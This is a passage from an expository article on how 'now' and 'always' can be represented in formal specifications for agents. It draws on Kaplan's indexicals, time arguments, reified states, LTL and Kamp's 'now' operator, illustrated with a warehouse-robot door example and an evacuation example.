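# Representing "now" and "always" in formal specifications for agents

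## What do "now" and "always" mean in an instruction to an agent?

A formal specification for an agent states, in a logical language, what the agent's behaviour must satisfy. People who program robots or verify software write these specifications, and many of them concern time, such as a requirement that a machine do something at once or keep a condition true for as long as it runs. English expresses these requirements with words like "now" and "always". To express them in a logical language, someone must first decide which times the words cover, and philosophers of language and computer scientists have worked out several ways to do this.

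Suppose that at 09:00 a supervisor gives a warehouse robot two instructions: "close the door now" and "always keep the door closed". Both seem clear enough, yet neither contains a time. Is the robot late if the door shuts at 09:01? Does "always" take in the coming night, or the minute before the supervisor spoke? The gap is already there in the plain sentence "the door is closed", which is true at some times and false at others. Suppose someone looks at the door once a minute:

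| Time | 09:00 | 09:01 | 09:02 | 09:03 | 09:04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | open | closed | closed | open | closed |

This record is a trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through. It has five states, but a trace can be infinite if the system should never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) entry describes the general form as a set of instants, a relation that orders them from earlier to later, and a labelling that assigns to each instant the basic sentences true at it. A sentence is therefore always true or false at a particular instant. In this record, the labelling assigns "the door is closed" to 09:01, 09:02 and 09:04.

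A specification divides the possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. An order is neither true nor false, but a description of the traces on which the robot obeys it is true or false of any given trace. A door takes a moment to close, so suppose that "close the door", taken as an order for time t, requires the door to be closed one minute after t. If the order is for 09:00, the trace in the table satisfies it. If it is for 09:02, the trace violates it, because the door is open at 09:03. Similarly, the trace violates "always keep the door closed" if "always" covers all five times, but satisfies it if "always" covers only 09:01 and 09:02. People who agree on every fact about the door can therefore disagree about whether the robot obeyed, because they take the order to refer to different times.

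### "Now" is an indexical

"Now" is an indexical, like "I", "here" and "today". David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) uses the term for words whose referent depends on the context of use (the speaker, time and place of the utterance) and whose meaning is a rule for finding that referent. An indexical has a single meaning that can pick out an unlimited number of things, so it differs from an ambiguous word such as "bank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry points out that "bank" has a short list of meanings from which a hearer must choose.

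Kaplan therefore divides meaning into character and content. The character of an expression is the rule that takes a context to a content. The content is what the speaker says in that context, and it is what we test for truth. The character of "now" is the rule that it refers to the time of the context, so at 09:00 it refers to 09:00. Every competent speaker knows this rule, even one who has lost track of the time. *On the Logic of Demonstratives* (1978) gives the example "I was insulted yesterday". Spoken by Kaplan on 21 April 1973, it has roughly the content of "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973", and anybody could express that content on any day by using the dated sentence.

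So repeating someone's words doesn't always repeat what they said. Kaplan takes this point from Gottlob Frege, who observed that someone who said something yesterday using "today" must use "yesterday" to say it again now. A supervisor who says "the door is open now" at 09:00 must say "the door was open five minutes ago" to repeat the claim at 09:05. A file that stores the original sentence preserves its character, but its content can be recovered only if the time is stored too.

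The rule doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. Kaplan admits that the word is vague about the length of time it refers to. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) treats "now" as a singular term like "I", except that it refers to different times rather than different people. P. F. Strawson objected that "now" sets no temporal boundaries and so is not a singular term at all. Quine replies that one can either defend vagueness or let "now" last exactly as long as the shortest sentence-like utterance that contains it. The second option would be useless in the warehouse, where the supervisor's sentence may well be over before the door has moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Perry concludes from this vagueness that the reference of "now" depends partly on what the speaker intends. The one-minute allowance in the door example is a stipulation like Quine's,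 but with a length that suits doors.

The same question arises if the supervisor leaves out "now" and says only "close the door". Some theorists count the present tense itself as an indexical.

### The context of use and the time of evaluation

So far, the time at which somebody spoke has also been the time at which one checked the door, but the two can differ. In Kaplan's example, a speaker says at time t0, "It will soon be the case that all that is now beautiful is faded." This is true if the inner sentence, "all that is now beautiful is faded", is true at a slightly later time t1, the time of evaluation. But "now" still refers to t0, the time of the context of use, because the speaker means the things that are beautiful when he speaks. If "now" referred to t1, he would be predicting that things will be beautiful and faded at the same time.

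The same applies to the door. At 09:00 the supervisor says, "In one minute the door will be in the position it is in now." We evaluate the inner sentence at 09:01, but "now" still refers to 09:00, so we compare the door's positions at those two times. The door was open at 09:00 and is closed at 09:01, so the prediction is false. If "now" referred to 09:01 instead, we would be comparing the door's position at 09:01 with itself, and the prediction would be true whatever the door did.

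Early formal theories, including Kaplan's own, evaluated every sentence against a single list of speaker, place, time and possible world. Kaplan argues that this fails. Anyone who understands "I am here now" knows that nobody can utter it falsely. To get this result, the theory must admit only lists in which the speaker is at the place at the time. But then "necessarily, I am here now" also comes out true on every list, even though that sentence is false, since the speaker could have been somewhere else. The theory therefore has to represent the context separately from the circumstance of evaluation. Kaplan credits Hans Kamp with showing in 1967 that "now" requires this separation in any language that also has operators such as "it will be the case that".

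### "Always" is a quantifier over times

Unlike "now", "always" generalises over times rather than referring to one, just as "every door" generalises over doors. Its formal counterpart is "for every time t in a certain range", and the sentence usually leaves out the range.

Speakers constantly restrict their quantifiers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher says "every student has a pencil" and means every student in her class. Theorists disagree about where the restriction comes from. On one view, quantifier phrases are themselves sensitive to context, so the restriction is part of the sentence's content. Kent Bach and Scott Soames hold that the content covers every student in the universe, and that the teacher uses the sentence to assert something narrower. The same dispute applies to "always". On Bach and Soames's view, the literal content of "always keep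 the door closed" covers centuries before there was a door, so no robot could satisfy it. On either view, the word does not supply the range of times the supervisor has in mind, such as from now on or while the robot is on duty.

Temporal logic has separate symbols for some of these ranges. In the system that Arthur Prior introduced in the 1950s, G means "it is always going to be the case that" and covers all later instants, while a defined symbol A covers past, present and future. Prior's G excludes the instant of evaluation, but computer scientists often include it. Suppose the door is open at 09:03 and closed at 09:04, the last instant in the trace. Evaluated at 09:03, "always closed" is true if the range excludes 09:03 and false if it includes it.

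"Always" most often means "from now on", which contains the indexical "now". An instruction that uses "always" can therefore be unclear in the same ways as one that uses "now".

### Sentences that keep their truth value

One remedy is to write what Quine calls eternal sentences, whose truth does not change. He removes tense from the verb and adds qualifiers such as "now", "before t" and "at t" where the meaning requires them. Adding "now" does not make a sentence eternal, because its referent still shifts, but adding a date does. "The door is closed at 09:00 on 7 October 2026" has the same truth value whenever anyone asks. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same proposition no matter who says it or when. He remarks that such sentences are very useful for leaving historical records. They seem just as useful for leaving instructions,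 but a robot must also know that it is now 09:00 before it can act on a sentence about 09:00, as Perry argued for people.

Including the time in a sentence's content has a drawback, which explains why two rival notations exist. Take Kaplan's sentence "I am writing", which he imagines himself uttering at 10 a.m. on 26 March 1977. If its content includes the date, its truth never changes, so it is pointless to ask whether that content will be true tomorrow, and operators like "it will be the case that" have no effect. If its content is just that Kaplan is writing, it is true at some times and false at others. Kaplan wants the operators to have an effect, so he takes contents to be neutral about time and adds "now" to the sentence when he needs the dated proposition. He also asks why, if every sentence contains a hidden "now", it doesn't also contain a hidden "actually", which would fix the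 possible world along with the time.

Both options are now working formalisms. A time argument, as in Closed(door, 09:00), writes the time into the sentence. A temporal operator is applied to a sentence without a time, such as Closed(door), and shifts the time at which that sentence is evaluated.

### Fixed and moving readings of "now"

Suppose the robot stores "close the door now" and consults it more than once. In Kaplan's terms, a robot on the fixed reading keeps the content that the sentence had at 09:00, so "now" refers to the same time at every consultation. On the moving reading, the robot keeps the sentence's character and treats each consultation as a new context of use, so "now" refers to the time of that consultation.

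In *Now*, the computer scientist Haythem Ismail draws a related distinction. When someone looks out of a window and says "It is now raining", "now" means the time of the remark. In a note on a door that reads "I am not in now", it means any time at which a visitor reads the note. Recorded telephone greetings work like the note. Ismail's two kinds of "now" closely match the two readings, though his first kind is fixed separately for each use, so the next remark about the weather has its own "now".

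Which reading is right depends on the instruction. Ismail gives a plan for crossing a road, in a form taken from Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque: if the walk light is on now, cross; otherwise do nothing. Here "now" must stand for whatever time someone carries out the plan. On the fixed reading, a pedestrian at noon would act on the state of the light when the programmer entered the plan. "Close the door now" usually needs the fixed reading, because a supervisor who says it at 09:00 rarely means that the robot should shut the door again every time it checks its instructions.

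The two readings give different results for the trace in the table. Suppose the robot consults the instruction at 09:00 and again at 09:02. On the fixed reading, only the door's state at 09:01 matters, and the robot has obeyed. On the moving reading, the door must also be closed at 09:03, but it is open then, so the robot has disobeyed. If the robot instead consults the instruction every minute from 09:00 to 09:03, the moving reading requires the door to be closed at 09:01, 09:02, 09:03 and 09:04. Consulted this often, a moving "now" imposes the same requirement as "always keep the door closed" over those four times.

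Anyone who writes such instructions faces three questions. How should a specification express the times? Does an objective written at 09:00 still have a definite meaning when an agent carries it out much later? And how do people and machines misread these instructions?

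## How does a time argument on each predicate represent "now" and "always"?

The most direct way to put times into a specification is to give every predicate an extra argument for the time. Closed(door) becomes Closed(door, t), which means "the door is closed at t". Logicians call this the method of temporal arguments. Long (1989), in *A review of temporal logics*, traces it to Bertrand Russell's work of 1903 and considers it in many respects the most intuitive way to add time to predicate logic, the ordinary logic of "every" and "some".

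### Building the notation

Gabbay (1985), in *Temporal Logic and Computer Science*, adds a time argument to every predicate, so L(x, y), "x loves y", becomes L(x, y, t). The rules for "and", "not" and "every" stay the same.

The notation also has to distinguish times from other objects, such as doors. Otherwise Closed(door, door) would be a well-formed sentence, and so would Long's example, "it is raining over London at time London". A sorted logic rules these out by reserving some variables for times and fixing which argument places they may fill.

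The times then need an order, written t < s when t is earlier than s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many possible axioms for this order. Typical ones are that no time is earlier than itself, that t < s and s < u together imply t < u, and that of any two different times one is earlier. Together, these three put all times on a single line. Weakening the last axiom so that it covers only the past allows several possible futures. The warehouse example also needs a next minute, t + 1, so its time runs in one-minute steps.

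Gabbay objects that much of the logic is now hidden, because what follows from a formula depends on axioms that the formula doesn't show. In the trace from 09:00 to 09:04, "the door is closed at every time after 09:04" is true because the trace has no later times, while "the door is closed at some time after 09:04" is false. If time had no last instant, the first sentence would imply the second. Two engineers could therefore write the same formula and draw different conclusions from it if only one of them assumed that the robot's shift ends.

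Finally, every t must be replaced by a specific time or bound by a quantifier. Closed(door, t) by itself is neither true nor false, because t has no specified value. Closed(door, 09:01) is true of the trace. So is ∃t Closed(door, t), "the door is closed at some time", but ∀t Closed(door, t), "the door is closed at every time", is false.

### Translating the two instructions

With the one-minute allowance from before, "close the door now" becomes

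Closed(door, now + 1)

and "always keep the door closed" becomes

∀t (R(t) → Closed(door, t)).

R is a predicate of times, and the formula requires something only at times that satisfy R. In Gabbay's translation of "Mary will always love John", R(t) is t > now, and Long translates Prior's operator G the same way. R(t) could also be t ≥ now, which includes the present minute, or OnDuty(robot, t). Each choice gives a different instruction, and a later section covers how to choose. One risk of using OnDuty(robot, t) is that if the robot never goes on duty, the formula is true whatever state the door is in.

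The term now + 1 is more exact than most speech. Long contrasts "the train leaves at 1407 hours", which a listener takes to mean within a minute or so, with "the party starts at 8", where an hour's delay may be normal. A time argument has no built-in tolerance, so the author has to write one into the formula. If the supervisor would accept a door that shuts any time in the next five minutes, it should be ∃t (now < t ≤ now + 5 ∧ Closed(door, t)).

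In return, the method handles sentences about several times without difficulty. Leaving out "soon", Kaplan's prediction that all that is now beautiful will be faded comes out as

∃t (t > now ∧ ∀x (Beautiful(x, now) → Faded(x, t))).

The formula has separate names for the time of speaking and the later time, so neither replaces the other. Kamp's "now" operator achieves the same effect in a language without names for times.

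The extra place also exposes choices that English conceals. Suppose the supervisor says "always keep every door closed", and the warehouse gets a new door next month. Does the order cover it? There are two candidate translations:

- ∀x (Door(x, now) → ∀t (R(t) → Closed(x, t)))
- ∀x ∀t (R(t) ∧ Door(x, t) → Closed(x, t))

The upper formula covers only the doors that exist when the supervisor speaks. It still covers them after someone has taken them down, which is presumably a mistake. The lower formula covers whatever is a door at the time in question, including the new door. An author who leaves the time argument off Door, reasoning that doors don't stop being doors, won't notice the choice between these two readings.

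Long connects this with the way classical logic treats objects as always existing. "There will be something that is p" and "there is something that will be p" become the same formula, although in ordinary speech only the second implies that the thing already exists. The permanence of objects is more obvious in a variant that Long attributes to Quine, which attaches the time to the object instead of the predicate. Closed(door-at-t) then describes one slice of the door's history. Since t can be any time, the logic has to give a meaning to the door as it was several million years ago.

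### Three ways to write "now"

The formula Closed(door, now + 1) does not specify what kind of symbol "now" is. Logicians have at least three options, which give different results when the robot stores the formula and rereads it later. Suppose the supervisor gives the order at 09:00 on 7 October 2026 and the door is closed at 09:01. The robot rereads the order at 09:00 the next morning, and the door is open at 09:01 that day.

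One option is to use a constant that names a date. Whoever stores the order replaces "now" with "09:00 on 7 October 2026". On the 8th the formula still concerns the 7th, so the robot has obeyed it. The formula has no tense and is an eternal sentence in Quine's sense. Long observes that happy(Bill, t) is the same statement whether t is past, present or future, so the stored order looks the same before and after its deadline. Prior thought that some things cannot be expressed this way at all. His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "Thank goodness, that's over!"

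Another option is a free variable, as in Closed(door, x + 1), which has no truth value until someone supplies x. The standard translation from temporal operators into predicate logic works this way. A formula with operators is true at a time t exactly when its translation is true with t as the value of the free variable. If the robot supplies the current time whenever it rereads the order, then when it rereads the order on the morning of the 8th, the order concerns 09:01 that day, and the robot is about to disobey it. If the robot instead supplies x once, when it stores the order, the result is the same as using the dated constant. A free variable therefore allows both the fixed and the moving reading, and the rule for supplying x determines which one applies.

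A free variable can also acquire a quantifier. Put one in front, with a range, and the result is

∀x (09:00 ≤ x ≤ 09:03 → Closed(door, x + 1)).

Under the moving reading, a robot that consulted the order every minute had to meet this same requirement. In this notation, the moving "now" and "always" differ only by a quantifier.

The third option is to keep "now" as a special term. Gabbay formalizes "John is taking a pill today and will take one every two days" with Take(J, pill, now) as the first clause, and he describes a flow of time as a set of times, an ordering and a designated time, now. Androutsopoulos's *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces to Temporal Databases* also includes a special term for the present in its language for questions about time. No quantifier can bind such a term, and it refers to whichever time the system designates, much as Kaplan's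 character yields a referent only when a context is given. When the robot rereads the formula on the 8th, the time "now" refers to depends on whether the robot's software has moved the designated time forward or kept the original one with the order.

| "Now" written as | Stored formula | Time it concerns when reread on 8 October | Has the robot complied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated constant | Closed(door, 09:01 on 7 October) | 09:01 on 7 October | Yes |
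| Free variable, filled in at each reading | Closed(door, x + 1) | 09:01 on 8 October | No |
| Special term | Closed(door, now + 1) | 09:01 on the day the system designates | Depends on the system |

The special term is probably the easiest of the three to misuse, because a formula containing "now" looks complete and will evaluate to true or false on either day. A formula with a free variable is visibly incomplete, and software that checks it should refuse to evaluate it.

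### Turning states into objects

An alternative notation keeps the time argument but moves it to a single predicate, Holds, so Closed(door, t) becomes Holds(closed(door), t). The lower-case closed(door) is a term rather than a sentence. It names the state of the door being closed and has no truth value by itself. Logicians call this reification, from the Latin for "thing".

Antony Galton, in *Operators vs Arguments*, introduces the idea with colours. White(x) describes an object, whereas Colour(x, white) relates it to a further object, the colour white. Only the second form lets one write "all the balls in the bag are the same colour" in the obvious way, as a claim that there is some colour that every ball has. He then turns to time, starting from Prior's notation Tₜp, "p is true at t". If p is a whole sentence, Tₜ is an operator on it. If p is a predicate of instants, the expression amounts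 to P(t), which is the method of temporal arguments. Prior discussed both analyses. He did not consider the one the reifiers adopted, which treats p as a name and T as an ordinary two-place predicate, T(p, t).

For the two door instructions the change makes no difference. Holds(closed(door), now + 1) is true whenever Closed(door, now + 1) is. It matters for an instruction such as "leave everything as it is now", which becomes

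∀p (Holds(p, now) → ∀t (R(t) → Holds(p, t))).

With time arguments alone, the author would have to write a separate clause for doors, lights, shelves and every other predicate. Long mentions the further benefit that one can attach more than truth to a state. For example, Possibly_true(colour(house1, red), c) records that the house is red with degree of certainty c.

The drawback is that the logic's own connectives don't work inside terms. The logic already defines ¬ in ¬Closed(door, t), but the term not(closed(door)) is only a name until an axiom connects it with closed(door). Galton gives the corresponding axiom for "if": when if(p, q) and p are both true at t, q is true at t. An author has to supply such rules for each connective that appears inside a state.

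Several well-known systems in artificial intelligence relate states to times in this way or in a close variant. James Allen's 1984 theory evaluates states over intervals. Holds(p, i) means that property p holds throughout interval i, while Occurs(e, i) means that event e takes up exactly i. A property that holds over an interval also holds over every part of it, but an event that occurs over an interval does not occur over any smaller part. "Keep the door closed" calls for a property, since a door that is closed for an hour is closed for every minute of that hour. "Close the door" calls for an event, since a closing that takes a minute does not happen within any ten seconds of that minute.

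Allen's theory handles "now" less well because it excludes instants. Allen holds that any time people can refer to in natural language is divisible. Long finds this strange in a theory meant for natural language, since "now" seems to be an instant, and suggests that "now" may have a grain size like other time expressions. He also shows that Allen's axiom for properties implies an endless series of ever smaller intervals inside any interval that has parts. A robot that checks the door once a minute has no such series of observations, so under that axiom its record could not support the claim that the door was closed from 09:01 to 09:02.

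The situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Pat Hayes published in 1969, replaces times with situations. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, and Closed(door, s) means the door is closed in situation s. Long therefore classes the calculus with the method of temporal arguments, though Galton notes that it also permits a form of Holds. Actions lead from one situation to another, so result(close(door), s) names the situation after someone closes the door in s. If s is the present situation, one can write "close the door now" as an instruction to reach result(close(door), s). "Always" needs more care because every action the robot might take has a resulting situation, even if the robot never takes it. As a result, ∀s also ranges over situations that never occur, and R has to exclude them.

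Long's main complaint is about simultaneous actions. Because each action is a function from one situation to the next, two things that happen together need their own function. His example is having to distinguish crossing a road from crossing a road while a pigeon flies overhead. This problem would arise constantly in a warehouse with a dozen robots.

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot's event calculus (1986) starts from events instead. Initiates(e, p) means that event e starts property p, and Terminates(e, p) means that e ends it. The system treats a property as continuing until it finds an event that ended it. If the robot's log contains a closing at 09:01 and nothing afterwards, the system concludes that the door is still closed at 09:02, even without an observation at that time. The programmer therefore doesn't have to restate at every minute what hasn't changed. But if someone opens the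 door at 09:03 and the event isn't logged, the system will still conclude that the robot has kept the door closed.

### The dispute over reification

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers disputed whether all this apparatus was necessary. According to Galton, Yoav Shoham argued in 1987 that if times are only arguments of predicates, one cannot state anything general about time. His example was "effects cannot precede their causes". Time arguments let one state this for particular causes and effects, such as a button and a door, but not for all causes and effects at once. Han Reichgelt made the same complaint about temporal operators that year.

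Galton then looks at how the participants wrote the sentence as a formula, which they did poorly. Shoham did not try. In Reichgelt's formula, if p causes q, then q never holds earlier than p. Suppose pressing a button causes the door to close, and the robot presses it at 09:00 and again at 09:03. The door is closed at 09:01, before the second press, so the formula is false even though nothing odd has happened. Fahiem Bacchus, Josh Tenenberg and Johannes Koomen proposed in 1991 that if a state has a cause, at least one of its causes comes before it. That is true of the button and the door, but it would remain true if another cause came afterwards, which the principle was supposed to forbid.

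The fault lies in the predicate Causes, which in both formulas relates states without their times. Galton gives each its own time:

∀p ∀q ∀t ∀t′ (Causes(p, t, q, t′) → t ≤ t′).

This general law is written in a reified language. With time arguments, one can write Causes(Press(button, t), Closed(door, t′)), where Causes joins two sentences as "because" does. Generalising this means quantifying over the predicates Press and Closed, which requires second-order logic, since it allows "for every property" as well as "for every object".

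So Shoham was right only about the first-order version of the method. How much this matters depends on what one wants from the logic. Automatic theorem provers work best with first-order logic, and Gabbay reports that its defenders always cite this advantage. Reification provides a good deal of second-order generality while staying within first-order logic.

Bacchus, Tenenberg and Koomen defended time arguments in another way. They built a logic that represents time only through such arguments, writing On(a, b, t) where a reifier would write True(on(a, b), t). They then translated Shoham's logic into it systematically and found the two equivalent. Galton points out, however, that Shoham's logic was not really reified, although Shoham called it that. Its p was a "primitive proposition", neither a name nor a sentence. The translation therefore shows that time arguments can do whatever Shoham's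 system did, but not that they can match a system that quantifies over states.

Galton's own proposal, from 1991, is to admit individual states and events but not general ones. "The door is closed at t" becomes

∃s (Closed(door, s) ∧ Holds(s, t)),

"The door is closed at t" becomes "there is a state that is a closure of the door, and it holds at t". The causal law is then a short first-order sentence about pairs of individual events, and its objects don't include propositions. In the warehouse trace, the door is in the same general state, closed, at 09:01 and at 09:04, but these are two individual states because the door was open in between.

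Anyone who counts states must be able to tell when two of them are the same, and Galton thinks that writers on AI rather neglected this requirement. His example is a later system by Lluís Vila and Reichgelt, which identifies an event by its type and time. If John opens two windows at once, openwindow(john, t) refers to both events. Specifying the window distinguishes them. This matters in practice for an agent under orders because a robot told to close two doors at 09:00 should not report success after closing one.

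These arguments don't justify reifying the door instructions, which concern only one door and one predicate. Closed(door, t) is shorter. Reification is worth the extra axioms when an instruction generalises over states, as "leave everything as it is now" does.

### Orders, plans and what actually happens

Another of Gabbay's examples shows a difficulty that both notations share. A bank will lend to a house buyer only if the buyer has insurance that pays off the loan at death. Suppose we define "x takes out a policy with company y at time t" as "for every s ≥ t, if x dies at s, then y pays at s". It would then be a contradiction to report that John took out a policy and the company failed to pay when he died, even though a company can break such a commitment.

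The same mistake is possible with orders. If "the supervisor ordered at 09:00 that the door always be closed" meant only ∀t (R(t) → Closed(door, t)), it would be logically impossible for the robot to disobey. The formula describes only obedience, so the giving of the order has to be recorded separately. Gabbay concludes that we need both the planned future and the real one for every moment, and that predicate logic represents them awkwardly.

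A more recent logic of intention, in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020), stores intentions and beliefs in separate databases. An intention is a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time for performing it. Beliefs are written as formulas with a time on every atom. For example, pₜ means that p is true at time t, and do(a)ₜ means that the agent performs a at t, which takes the world from t to t + 1. The times are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Earlier logics of intention mostly used temporal operators, but van Zee and colleagues chose explicit times to model when an agent will act as well as what it is committed to.

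The motivating example, which has several versions, is a household robot called Bobby. In the last version, Bobby is told to buy ingredients at 2pm and cook at 6pm. Around noon, someone else tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours. Bobby starts cleaning at once and misses the shopping, so there is no dinner. If every intention had a time, the clash could be detected at noon. In the logic, an agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent only if it believes that it can perform all its intended actions together. Suppose Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both. It may believe that do(food)₀ and do(equip)₁ are each possible and still have to reject the pair of intentions.

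A plan with explicit times can still be unreasonable. Van Zee and colleagues describe a case where Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank at time 1. The two intentions are coherent, and together they may imply do(rob)₁, even if Bobby wants to avoid robbery by any means.

In this notation, if minute 0 is 09:00, the warehouse order to "close the door now" is the intention (close, 0), and its result is due at time 1, as the one-minute allowance requires. The grammar has fixed numbers where the method of temporal arguments has variables, so "always keep the door closed" has to be written out for each time, as in closed₁ ∧ closed₂ ∧ closed₃ ∧ closed₄. No formula of this logic can cover an unlimited range of times.

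The grammar also has no symbol for "now". Van Zee and colleagues assume that a separate planner supplies the database with dated actions, so someone or something has already turned "immediately" into a number. Two people who read (close, 0) and share a clock must agree on which minute it refers to, but they can still disagree about whether 0 was the right number for the supervisor's "now", or whether a list of four minutes was long enough for "always", and nothing in the formulas would settle it.

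## Can temporal operators express "now" without naming times?

Temporal operators let an author refer to other times without numbering them. Besides G ("at every later time"), Prior's tense logic has F ("at some later time") and two operators for the past, P ("at some earlier time") and H ("at every earlier time"). Authors can combine them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does when it translates "It will always be the case that Prior invented Tense Logic" as GP(Prior invents Tense Logic). Hamblin and Prior showed that if time is linear, any string of these operators reduces to at most two, and they counted 15 different combinations.

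A sentence without a temporal operator counts as present tense. "The door is closed now" therefore becomes *closed*, evaluated at the time of speaking, and the logic needs no symbol for "now". This works as long as "now" is outside the scope of every other operator, but the operators described so far may not be enough when it is inside one.

### Linear temporal logic

Computer scientists mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977. Its traces are infinite sequences of states, one for each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. LTL drops the past operators, includes the present in F and G, and adds X ("next") and U ("until"). The table gives each operator's condition and its translation into time arguments. φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and φ(s) is the translation of φ with s as its time.

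| Formula | True at t if | With time arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | φ is true at the next time | φ(t + 1) |
| Fφ | φ is true at t or some later time | ∃s (s ≥ t ∧ φ(s)) |
| Gφ | φ is true at t and every later time | ∀s (s ≥ t → φ(s)) |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at t or some later time, and φ is true at every time from t until then | ∃s (s ≥ t ∧ ψ(s) ∧ ∀u (t ≤ u < s → φ(u))) |

To translate a nested formula, one starts with the outermost operator. For example, GF closed becomes ∀s (s ≥ t → ∃u (u ≥ s ∧ Closed(door, u))), which means that however long one waits, the door will be closed then or at some later time.

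With the one-minute allowance, the supervisor's order "close the door now" becomes X closed, and "always keep the door closed" becomes G closed. LTL needs an infinite trace, so we assume the door stays closed for good after the recorded trace ends at 09:04. Then X closed is true at 09:00 and false at 09:02, and G closed is false at 09:00 and true at 09:04. FG closed, "at some time the door will be closed for good", is already true at 09:00. X closed is like a formula with a free variable, because the minute it refers to depends on when it is evaluated.

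### What the operators can express

Every LTL formula has a counterpart with time arguments. The main result in the other direction comes from Kamp's 1968 dissertation, which introduced U and its mirror image S ("since"). Kamp proved that S and U together can express every temporal operator definable in first-order logic, provided time meets certain conditions.

Time must form a single line on which no time is earlier than itself. The line must also have no gaps, meaning that any set of times with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The real numbers and the warehouse's whole minutes meet this condition. The rational numbers don't, because the rationals whose square is less than 2 have no rational least upper bound. The theorem also uses strict versions of S and U, which exclude the present. Strict U can define X φ as ⊥ U φ, where ⊥ is a sentence that is never true. This formula means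 that φ is true at a later time with no time in between. The definition fails for LTL's U, so LTL has X as a separate operator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two results for orderings of time that don't meet Kamp's conditions. Stavi extended the theorem to all linear orders by adding two more operators. Gabbay showed that no finite number of new operators is enough for all partial orders, in which two times may be neither earlier nor later than each other.

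LTL also doesn't need S if formulas are evaluated only at the first state of a trace. Gabbay proved that any formula with past operators has a future-only equivalent that is true at the first state of exactly the same traces. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) gives an example that fits the warehouse. If H includes the present, "the light stays on until the door is closed" can be written as light U closed or as F(closed ∧ H(light ∨ closed)). The two formulas agree at the first state but can differ at a later one, because H also covers the states before it, when the light may have been off while the door was open.

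Kamp's theorem covers predicates whose only argument is a time, such as Closed(t), but not predicates like Inside(x, t), which also take a person as an argument.

### The evacuation order

Suppose a fire warden needs to formalise the sentence "at some time everyone now in the building will be outside". Time arguments make this easy:

∃t (t > now ∧ ∀x (Inside(x, now) → Outside(x, t))).

With operators, the warden has to put F somewhere. It can go in front of Outside or in front of the whole sentence:

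- ∀x (Inside x → F Outside x)
- F ∀x (Inside x → Outside x)

Two traces illustrate these formulas. Each has two occupants, Ann and Ben, and a firefighter, Cal, who starts outside. The table lists who is inside.

| Trace | Minute 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Ann, Ben | Ben | Ann |
| Rescue | Ann, Ben | Cal | Cal |

In the first trace, Ann steps out, then comes back in as Ben leaves. Ann and Ben are never outside together, so the warden's sentence is false at minute 0. But ∀x (Inside x → F Outside x) is true, because each of them is outside at some time and the formula allows a different time for each person.

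In the rescue trace, Ann and Ben are both outside at minute 1, and the warden's sentence is true. The formula F ∀x (Inside x → Outside x) is false because Cal is inside from minute 1 on. With F in front, Inside x refers to the people inside at the later time. Nobody can be inside and outside at once, so the formula is true only if the building is empty at some time.

If everyone is always either inside or outside, an empty building makes the warden's sentence true, and the warden's sentence implies ∀x (Inside x → F Outside x). Neither implication holds in reverse. This last formula would therefore pass an evacuation in which people took turns being outside, while a formula that requires an empty building would fail a successful evacuation if a firefighter had gone in.

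Past operators help if the warden knows how long the evacuation will take. If Y means "one minute ago", then XX ∀x (YY Inside x → Outside x) means that everyone inside now will be outside in two minutes, because the two Ys undo the two Xs. But F can move the time of evaluation forward by any number of minutes, so no fixed number of Ys will always return it to now.

### Kamp's second time

Kamp's solution was to evaluate every formula at a pair of times, the time of speaking, s, and the time of evaluation, t. Let Now stand for his operator. (Kamp himself wrote N, a letter that computer scientists later used for something else.) The conditions are:

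- Inside x is true at (s, t) if x is inside at t.
- Fφ is true at (s, t) if φ is true at (s, u) for some u from t on.
- Now φ is true at (s, t) if φ is true at (s, s).

F changes only the second time, so the first is still available however many operators intervene. The warden can write

F ∀x (Now Inside x → Outside x).

In the rescue trace, evaluation starts at (0, 0), and F moves it to (0, 1). For each person x, Now moves the evaluation of Inside x back to (0, 0), where Inside x is true of Ann and Ben but not of Cal. Outside x is evaluated at (0, 1), where it is true of Ann and Ben, so the formula is true. When Ann and Ben take turns, they are not both outside at any later minute, so the formula is false.

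In *关于“现在”算子冗余性的一个注记*, a note on whether the "now" operator is redundant, 孙 and 郭 (2023) trace how the idea spread. Kamp sent Prior his seminar notes on "now" in 1967 and published his own paper in 1971. Many regard that paper as the start of the technical study of indexicals, and Kaplan extended its approach to words other than "now".

Adding the second time changes what counts as a logical truth. The formula closed ↔ Now closed is true whenever someone utters it, because the two times are then the same. In ordinary tense logic, putting G in front of a logical truth always gives another logical truth, but here it may not. If the door is open at 09:00 and closed at 09:01, G(closed ↔ Now closed) is false when spoken at 09:00, because at 09:01 closed is true and Now closed is still false. Similarly, Kaplan's "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, but putting "necessarily" in front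 can make it false.

Kamp's operator captures only one use of the English word "now". *Formal properties of 'now' revisited* discusses a sentence about a man who stopped talking to his friends because "he was now a big shot politician". This "now" refers to a time in the story, so the paper rejects the view that the word's meaning automatically selects the time of utterance. Rey Sampedro (2016) explores the more general hypothesis that English has grammatical devices that shift times. Some founders of formal semantics held this view about English tenses and about "now" and "then".

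### When "now" is redundant

Kamp also proved that in propositional tense logic, which has no "every" or "some" for objects, "now" adds nothing that a speaker could not already express. Blackburn and Jørgensen, in *Indexical Hybrid Tense Logic*, explain this with an argument from Balder ten Cate. Take the earlier prediction that in one minute the door will be in the position it is in now:

X (closed ↔ Now closed).

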